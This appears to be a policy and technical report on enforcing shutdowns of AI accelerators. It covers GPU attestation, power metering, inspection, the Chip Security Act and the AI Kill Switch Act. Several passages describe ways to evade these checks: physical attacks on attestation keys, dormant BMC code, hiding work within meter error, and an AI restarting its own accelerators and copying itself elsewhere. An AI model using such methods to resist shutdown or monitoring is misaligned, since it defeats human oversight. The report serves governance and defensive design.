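2. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short number that changes if the firmware changes. It combines the secret key with some of these measurements to produce an attestation key.
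3. The verifier, a program that checks the GPU for the customer, collects a chain of five certificates linking the attestation key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the last certificate in case the server's software supplies a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether any have been revoked.
4. The verifier requests a report and includes a nonce, so that the GPU can't reply with an old report.
5. The GPU returns a report with 64 records, signed with the attestation key. Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
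6. The verifier downloads the correct values from NVIDIA and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work.

The customer can run the verifier locally or use NVIDIA's online service, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. Intel has its own verification service, but it checks only the evidence from the server's main processor and passes the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

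NVIDIA therefore makes the GPU, signs its firmware, publishes the reference values and often does the checking. This is convenient for a cloud customer who already trusts NVIDIA, but less useful to a government that suspects an American chipmaker of hiding something. Such a government could write its own verifier, but it would still need NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

### Which chips attestation covers

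GPU attestation is no longer limited to one GPU at a time, a limit that would make it of little use for checking a large training run. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the company's online attestation service began with single H100s in July 2023, added groups of GPUs and the switches between them in August 2024, and added the Blackwell generation in January 2025. Researchers often describe the one-GPU limit as current, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* did so in April 2026.

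| System | Largest protected group | Encryption between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, single-GPU mode | 1 GPU | Not applicable |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | No |
| B300 (Blackwell) | 8 GPUs | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors | Yes |

NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin system at the CES trade show in 2026, and VentureBeat described it as the first to protect a whole rack in this way. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 such racks, so a regulator would still have to combine many reports.

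On Blackwell systems, a remote customer checks a report from the main processor and one from the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only if both are valid, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested groups of B300 GPUs and found that a customer cannot verify the software that the server's owner runs to set up the switches between the GPUs, or the routes that software has programmed. This matters little for checking that one GPU runs approved firmware, but it would matter more for a limit on how many GPUs may work together, because that limit depends on how the GPUs are connected.

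A regulator that required confidential mode would also slow some AI services. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode did arithmetic at 99.8% of its normal speed, but a server running a language model for users produced 13–27% less output, mainly because data moved more slowly between the processor and the GPU. They could reduce the loss by changing the software.

Attestation also covers some of the small chips that stay on after shutdown. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the switch trays in a GB200 rack, where separate root-of-trust chips measure the firmware of the main processor, the BMC, two switch chips and a programmable logic chip. The BMC collects the signed reports and passes them to the outside verifier. It does not have the signing keys, so a compromised BMC should not be able to forge a report, though it could withhold one. The verifier should choose the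 nonce, because one of NVIDIA's tools lets the BMC generate it if the user doesn't supply one.

These details apply to the switch trays, and the BMC in a compute tray may attest differently. According to NVIDIA, the BlueField-3 network processor also supports attestation, and its own BMC handles the requests.

A clean report from a BMC does not rule out a compromise. On the switch tray, the root-of-trust chip measures the firmware stored in the BMC's permanent memory. An intruder who took over the running program through a flaw might leave the stored copy unchanged, and the report would look normal. The report can still identify BMCs with outdated firmware, including versions with known flaws.

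### Why silence is ambiguous

When a GPU doesn't return a valid report, cloud customers don't send it their data. A regulator who has ordered accelerators to shut down, however, expects them not to respond. An accelerator without power won't respond, but neither will one running at full speed if its owner disconnects it from the network or refuses to answer.

Confidential computing does not solve this problem. Gu and colleagues explain that it protects data from being read or altered but does not guarantee that the machine stays available. Anyone who controls the server can interrupt the service at will, and so can also stop the reports.

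A valid attestation report doesn't prove that a GPU has stopped either. NVIDIA describes attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, and both can be true whether the GPU is idle or training a model.

The H100 has internal counters that track arithmetic operations, memory use and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers adapting them for regulators, but rates this as the weakest of three metering approaches if the owner wants to cheat. Engineers designed the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them.

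A counter that can only go up would be better, and O'Gara and colleagues include one among the components that hardware controls might need. If a regulator read it before a shutdown and again after the restart, an increase would show that work was done in between. The regulator would learn this only after the restart, and not at all if the accelerator never restarted.

The nonce limits how old a report can be, but valid reports at noon and one o'clock leave the hour between them unaccounted for. More frequent requests shorten the gaps, but the reports still describe firmware and settings rather than activity.

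Attestation is more useful when accelerators restart, because a regulator can check that they run approved firmware, including any that enforces a licence, before anyone gives them work. Expiring licences also make missing reports less of a problem. If a regulator gives new licences only to accelerators that send valid reports, as Petrie suggests, any accelerator that sends none will eventually be unlicensed, whether it is unplugged, disconnected or held by an owner who refuses to cooperate. This works only if the owner has not disabled the licence check.

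Physical access can undermine the reports. According to SecurityWeek, researchers disclosed an attack called TEE.fail in October 2025. It lets someone with access to a server obtain attestation keys and run AI workloads without the protections that customers expect. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protections. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and plans no fix.

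That position is reasonable for many cloud customers, who can expect a large cloud company to guard its buildings. It is a serious weakness if the adversary owns smuggled accelerators and controls the building they are in. Attestation remains better evidence when the adversary is an outside intruder or an AI system on the server, because neither normally has physical access.

### What a power meter can detect

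A power meter on a data centre's supply cable works without relying on data from the accelerators. It can clearly show that large-scale computation has stopped, because accelerators use far more electricity when working than when idle.

Hailu's *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* shows an H100 using 67 watts with no programs running, compared with a limit of 700. That reading comes from NVIDIA's monitoring software inside the server. A regulator would want a separate meter on the power cable, because someone who controls a server might be able to falsify its internal readings.

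The table covers a data centre with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. The 10 watts for each server's BMC is an illustrative assumption, not a manufacturer's figure. The table leaves out the processors, fans, cooling and other standby chips. The last column shows how much extra work could go unnoticed if the regulator's estimate were off by 5%.

| State | Calculation | Total power | Work that a 5% error could hide |
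|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs at their limit | 10,000 × 700 W | 7,000 kW | Not applicable |
| All GPUs on but idle | 10,000 × 67 W | 670 kW | About 53 GPUs at full power |
| Servers shut down, BMCs on | 1,250 × 10 W | 12.5 kW | Less than one GPU at full power |

The meter could easily distinguish the three states. It would also be much more sensitive after a shutdown than when the GPUs were idle. Idle GPUs use so much electricity that the owner could run dozens at full power within the meter's margin of error. With the servers shut down, restarting even one server would stand out, particularly since its processors and fans would start along with its GPUs. A regulator who relies on metering should therefore insist that owners shut down the servers, not just stop giving them work.

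The meter would show almost nothing about what the BMCs were doing. If malicious code made one BMC use an extra watt, the total would rise from 12,500 to 12,501 watts. Even a meter on that single server might not detect the code, because it could use the same power as the BMC's normal program.

The iPhone's radio chips also drained the battery too slowly for owners to notice. A BMC can start a server with a brief command. The meter would not detect the command, but it would detect the GPUs' power draw once they began to work.

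The regulator also has to account for power from any generator or battery on the site, which a meter on the grid connection would not measure.

### Telling AI from other computation

A partial shutdown is harder to check than a complete one. If a government bans AI training but lets the same data centre run weather forecasts, high power use doesn't show that the owner has broken the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that large scientific and financial calculations also use a lot of power. It found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training, and argues that regulators need these error rates before they base decisions on the method.

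The training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, shows how easily a banned project could be lost in a busy site's total. It used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day:

3,600 kWh ÷ 24 hours = 150 kW

This is only about 2% of the 7,000 kilowatts that the GPUs in the example use at full power, but it would be conspicuous if the servers were supposed to be shut down.

More detailed measurements can help. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from a computer's power and memory use, network traffic and processor activity. The software was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. But they tested it in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

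Even 95% accuracy could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which ten are secret AI training, and that the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch nine or ten of the secret jobs, but it would also flag about 50 of the 990 legitimate ones:

990 × 0.05 = 49.5

About five out of six alarms would be false. This might be acceptable if an alarm led to a few questions from an inspector, but not if it automatically turned off the accelerators.

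### Heat and network traffic

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a thermal image is a rough substitute for a power meter. It can also reveal undeclared data centres and heat from computers that run on a private generator. For this reason, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists remote infrared imaging among the available methods. But a BMC's few watts would be undetectable from outside a building, and a thermal image can't distinguish AI from weather forecasting any better than a meter can.

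A quiet network is poor evidence that accelerators have stopped. Large training runs usually need accelerators to exchange data constantly, but newer methods need much less communication. INTELLECT-1, a language model, was trained on widely separated computers that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An inspector looking for continuous heavy traffic between sites could miss such a run. Traffic over the direct links between GPUs in one server also never reaches the outside network.

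Network monitoring works better for the small controllers that a power meter can't check. A power-on command or an unexpected login uses almost no electricity, but someone watching the management network can see it. Malicious code that sends nothing and waits for a set time would escape both methods until it started the server, when the power meter would detect the change.

### Inspection and evidence of tampering

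Inspectors can check things that remote measurements miss, such as whether a cable bypasses the meter or an accelerator has disappeared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classifies physical inspection as possible today, since it needs no new technology. The main drawbacks of inspection are that it takes a lot of labour and that inspectors can't be present all the time.

An inspector can open a breaker and put a numbered seal on it. If the seal is broken or missing at the next visit, someone may have restored the power in between. The seal doesn't prevent this, and the inspector doesn't find out until that visit, but it works without electricity or firmware.

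*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a similar standard for accelerators. It argues that the protection regulators need depends on who owns the hardware, and that they should not expect any hardware to be tamper-proof. For companies and well-funded criminal groups, it is enough that evading the controls costs more than complying with them. A state may be able to defeat the controls almost regardless of cost, so the realistic aim is for tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks declared nuclear material and facilities but cannot physically stop a country from misusing them.

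One argument for this standard is that physical attacks are slow and risky. Gu and colleagues note that opening a modern GPU to reach its internal connections is likely to destroy it. Attacking enough GPUs for a large training run would also leave many altered chips for inspectors to find.

Suppose that a site has 10,000 accelerators and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. If the owner has altered 100, and the inspectors always recognise an altered one, the chance that they find at least one is about 95%:

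1 − (1 − 300 ÷ 10,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the owner has altered only ten accelerators, the chance of detection falls to about 26%. Inspection is therefore much better at detecting a project that needs many accelerators than one that needs a single server. Ten accelerators are far too few to train a frontier model, but they may be enough to run an existing one.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise tampering, which is an open research problem. O'Gara and colleagues call for better protection against physical attacks, possibly including attacks by states. If someone adds a backdoor to the design before manufacture, every accelerator in the production run will have it, so comparing accelerators from the same run will not reveal it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such a backdoor as a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips.

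Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody can act on it in time. A government may comply with a treaty because it fears sanctions if inspectors catch it cheating, even months later. An AI system that has restarted its own accelerators may have no reason to fear sanctions, and it could have copied itself elsewhere by the next inspection. A continuously monitored power meter is therefore more useful than a seal against such a system, provided that someone is ready to cut the power when the reading rises.

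## Laws, chipmakers and who would hold the switch

Two bills in the US Congress are relevant to AI off-switches, but neither would require one in an accelerator. The Chip Security Act would help the government check whether exported accelerators are where they should be. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a company to shut down an AI system but leave the method to the company. Neither bill was law on 9 December 2026, although the Chip Security Act was close.

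### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced AI chips to China. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version on 26 March 2026 and announced it in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export. The mechanism need not be part of the chip. The definition, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), covers "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", and the first example is a periodic on-site audit. If the department allowed it, an exporter could comply by sending someone to count the chips. The Congressional Budget Office's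 *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also mentions location trackers and legal attestations. A legal attestation is a company's statement about its chips, not a report signed by a device.

Rehman, a blogger who supports the bill's aims, points out that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. An owner who knew the date could move accelerators before the auditors arrived.

The most technical option is a location check based on the travel time of a signal. A trusted server sends a message to the accelerator and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must have come from no more than 150 kilometres away:

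300,000 km per second × 0.001 seconds ÷ 2 = 150 km

An owner can make the accelerator seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. The weak point is the accelerator's signing key, because somebody who extracted it could answer from the permitted place while the accelerator was elsewhere. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues for the bill, puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles, and expects a software update to be enough to add it. The group also stresses that an accelerator in the wrong country would keep working normally. Location checking is therefore not an off-switch, though a regulator could use it to identify which accelerators to stop licensing.

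### The clause on off-switches

In June 2026 Huizenga offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains a clause that bars reading the law as directing the department to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes nearly the same clause from an earlier version, so the committee's March text very probably had it too.

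Under the clause, the law does not instruct the department to require an off-switch, so the group goes too far when it concludes that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. Chipmakers could still add one voluntarily, and the law would not direct the department to limit its other export-control enforcement powers. Within two years the department would also have to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips, and an expiring licence is one such way.

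The June wording also does not direct the department to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. The requirement covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it would not apply to accelerators in an American data centre.

Earlier plans went further than the bill, which kept mostly the tracking. Before the bill existed, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who later became one of its sponsors, wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an early text would have had the department assess mechanisms that slow a chip down or disable it.

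The June version also weakened some of the tracking. The March version required a rule making companies tell the department when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. Under the June version, the rule "may" include that duty.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. In early December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated defence bill includes the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish report that draws on the South China Morning Post and Bloomberg. Negotiators released the bill on 8 December,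 and both chambers still had to vote. Its wording on off-switches could differ from the June amendment, so anyone relying on that clause will need to check the final law.

### Whether chipmakers could comply

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

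Foster sponsors the bill and so has an interest in making it look practical, but other evidence supports the account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and mentions working prototypes on H100s. The industry's doubts are more convincing about scale and about data centres with no outside network connection, though the bill would let those data centres use audits instead. This evidence doesn't establish whether an off-switch is feasible, because a location check doesn't have to stop an accelerator or withstand an owner's attempts to keep it running.

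On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would make a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their accelerators for government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

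CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that NVIDIA made the announcement in the week its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China. Fleet Intelligence had been optional when NVIDIA introduced it in 2025. NVIDIA said then that the tool could not shut down a GPU remotely, according to the investor site Parameter. NVIDIA did not mention adding that ability in the November announcement.

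Foster wants to return to the original plan and intends to propose a law in the new year requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. The licence would be verified before a chip could connect. This would be much closer to the off-switches that Petrie and others have designed, but its value would depend on where the licence is checked. A check by a cloud company's network would not stop an owner who runs a private network.

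### What the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current two-year term ends in early January 2027.

Under the draft text that Lieu posted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the power to order a shutdown belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The secretary acts through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. One of these incidents must also have occurred outside a test:

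- someone or something sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut down the AI system;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- the system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

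The bill applies to companies that operate a large AI system, or a product built on one, and offer it to others. The company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, and developing the system must have used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. A secret project on smuggled accelerators would not be covered, because it would neither earn that revenue nor offer the system to others. A developer could also avoid the definition by keeping its most capable model for internal use, although the department could change the definition by rule.

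The bill would require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop the system from answering users, cut off particular accounts and shut the system down. It doesn't require a hardware switch, so a company could comply with an ordinary software command, and it doesn't specify whether the accelerators may stay powered or run something else after a shutdown. Companies would also have to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Keeping them would help investigators, but it would also allow someone to start the same system again.

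After a shutdown, the company must confirm to the department that it carried out the order, and the department must verify this through an audit, remote data, an inspection or other forensic work. An inspection with a power meter would meet this requirement, but so would a much weaker check based on the company's own logs.

A company that defies an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, which is about 15% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. However, a technical defect that puts a company in breach does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off-switch failed in an emergency because of such a defect might therefore face no penalty.

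| | Chip Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Foster's planned licence law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Detect smuggled chips | Stop an AI system after a serious incident | Stop unlicensed GPUs from operating |
| Applies to | Exported chips for AI data centres | Companies with large commercial AI systems | Advanced GPUs |
| Stops computation | No | Yes, if the company's controls work | Yes, if the licence check works |
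| Requires an off-switch in hardware | No | No | Not yet known |
| Status on 9 December 2026 | In the negotiated defence bill | Introduced | Not yet introduced |

### Why owners object to a remote switch

Owners of thousands of accelerators have reason to worry about a switch that someone else controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), NVIDIA argues that a built-in way to disable GPUs would damage trust in American technology and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who gained control of it could shut down hospital scanners, air-traffic radar or whole data centres.

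NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip as a historical example. The US National Security Agency introduced this encryption chip in 1993, and it let the government keep keys to private communications. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government gave it up after a public backlash.

The concern about hackers is well founded, because intruders have already exploited flaws in servers' always-on management controllers, which can force a machine off. With an off-switch, an intruder could threaten every accelerator that accepts the same key, rather than only the servers within reach. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy has warned that even the Chip Security Act's tracking mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities.

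NVIDIA also rejects a comparison with Find My on phones, arguing that users control optional software features. Classen and colleagues' iPhone study shows that this control is limited, because an attacker who had taken over iOS could keep the Bluetooth chip running whatever the owner had chosen. Fleet Intelligence, which was once optional, is now mandatory for some customers.

Foreign owners also worry that the US government could use the switch against them. On 31 July 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator relied on unnamed American experts who had supposedly "revealed" that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The Taipei Times (2025) linked the meeting to China's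 concern about American proposals for tracking. NVIDIA published its statement the following week, in English and Chinese.

NVIDIA's denial is clear, but a Chinese buyer can't easily check it because NVIDIA writes and signs the GPU's firmware. An American regulator would have the same problem confirming that an off-switch was present and working.

### Who would hold the keys

Designers of off-switches have three main replies to these objections: expiring licences, keys divided among several parties, and designs that outsiders can inspect.

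An expiring licence removes the need for a shutdown command, which is the command a hacker would most want to forge. An intruder without the signing key can only block new licences, so the owner has time to bring one in by another route before the current one expires. This does little for an owner who fears the government, because a government that holds the key can stop the accelerators by not signing new licences.

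Letting licences expire also changes the owner's legal position, because the regulator issues no order to challenge. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the department to reconsider an order and then challenge it in a federal appeals court, though the shutdown would stay in force while the department reconsidered. A licensing law would therefore need to give owners a right to challenge a refusal or a delay, with a deadline short enough that they get a decision before the last licence runs out.

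If the key is divided, several parties must sign each licence. Petrie suggested this as a defence against theft, but the number of signatures required also determines who can turn accelerators off. The table shows the effect with five key-holders, such as five governments.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief needs to forge one | Key-holders who must refuse to stop an accelerator |
|---|---|---|
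| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If all five governments must sign for accelerators to keep running, forgery is hardest, but any one of them can shut down everybody's accelerators by refusing. If one signature is enough, no government can shut them down alone, but anyone who steals a single key can keep accelerators running. Requiring three of five is a compromise, but it works only if the key-holders are independent, since three close allies could act as one. If accelerators instead run until they receive a signed stop signal, requiring more signatures makes them harder to turn off.

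China's questions about the H20 show why inspection matters. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose publishing the design of their guarantee processor, which would let Chinese and American engineers look for a hidden shutdown command themselves. The engineers would still need evidence that the manufactured chip matches the design. The proposal also includes a permanent minimum for small groups of accelerators, which would limit what a hostile key-holder could do. A hospital with a few GPUs could keep its scanners running during a dispute, but anyone could also keep running an AI system small enough to fit on the same number of GPUs.

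These arrangements don't address the chipmaker's own signing key. If the licence check is in firmware, NVIDIA could sign a version that skips the check or one that stops the chip from running, and a government with legal authority over NVIDIA might be able to compel it to do either. The owner would have to install the new firmware, so an owner who refuses updates has some protection. A separate guarantee processor would take the decision away from NVIDIA, but somebody would have to sign that processor's updates too, and rival governments would have to agree on who.
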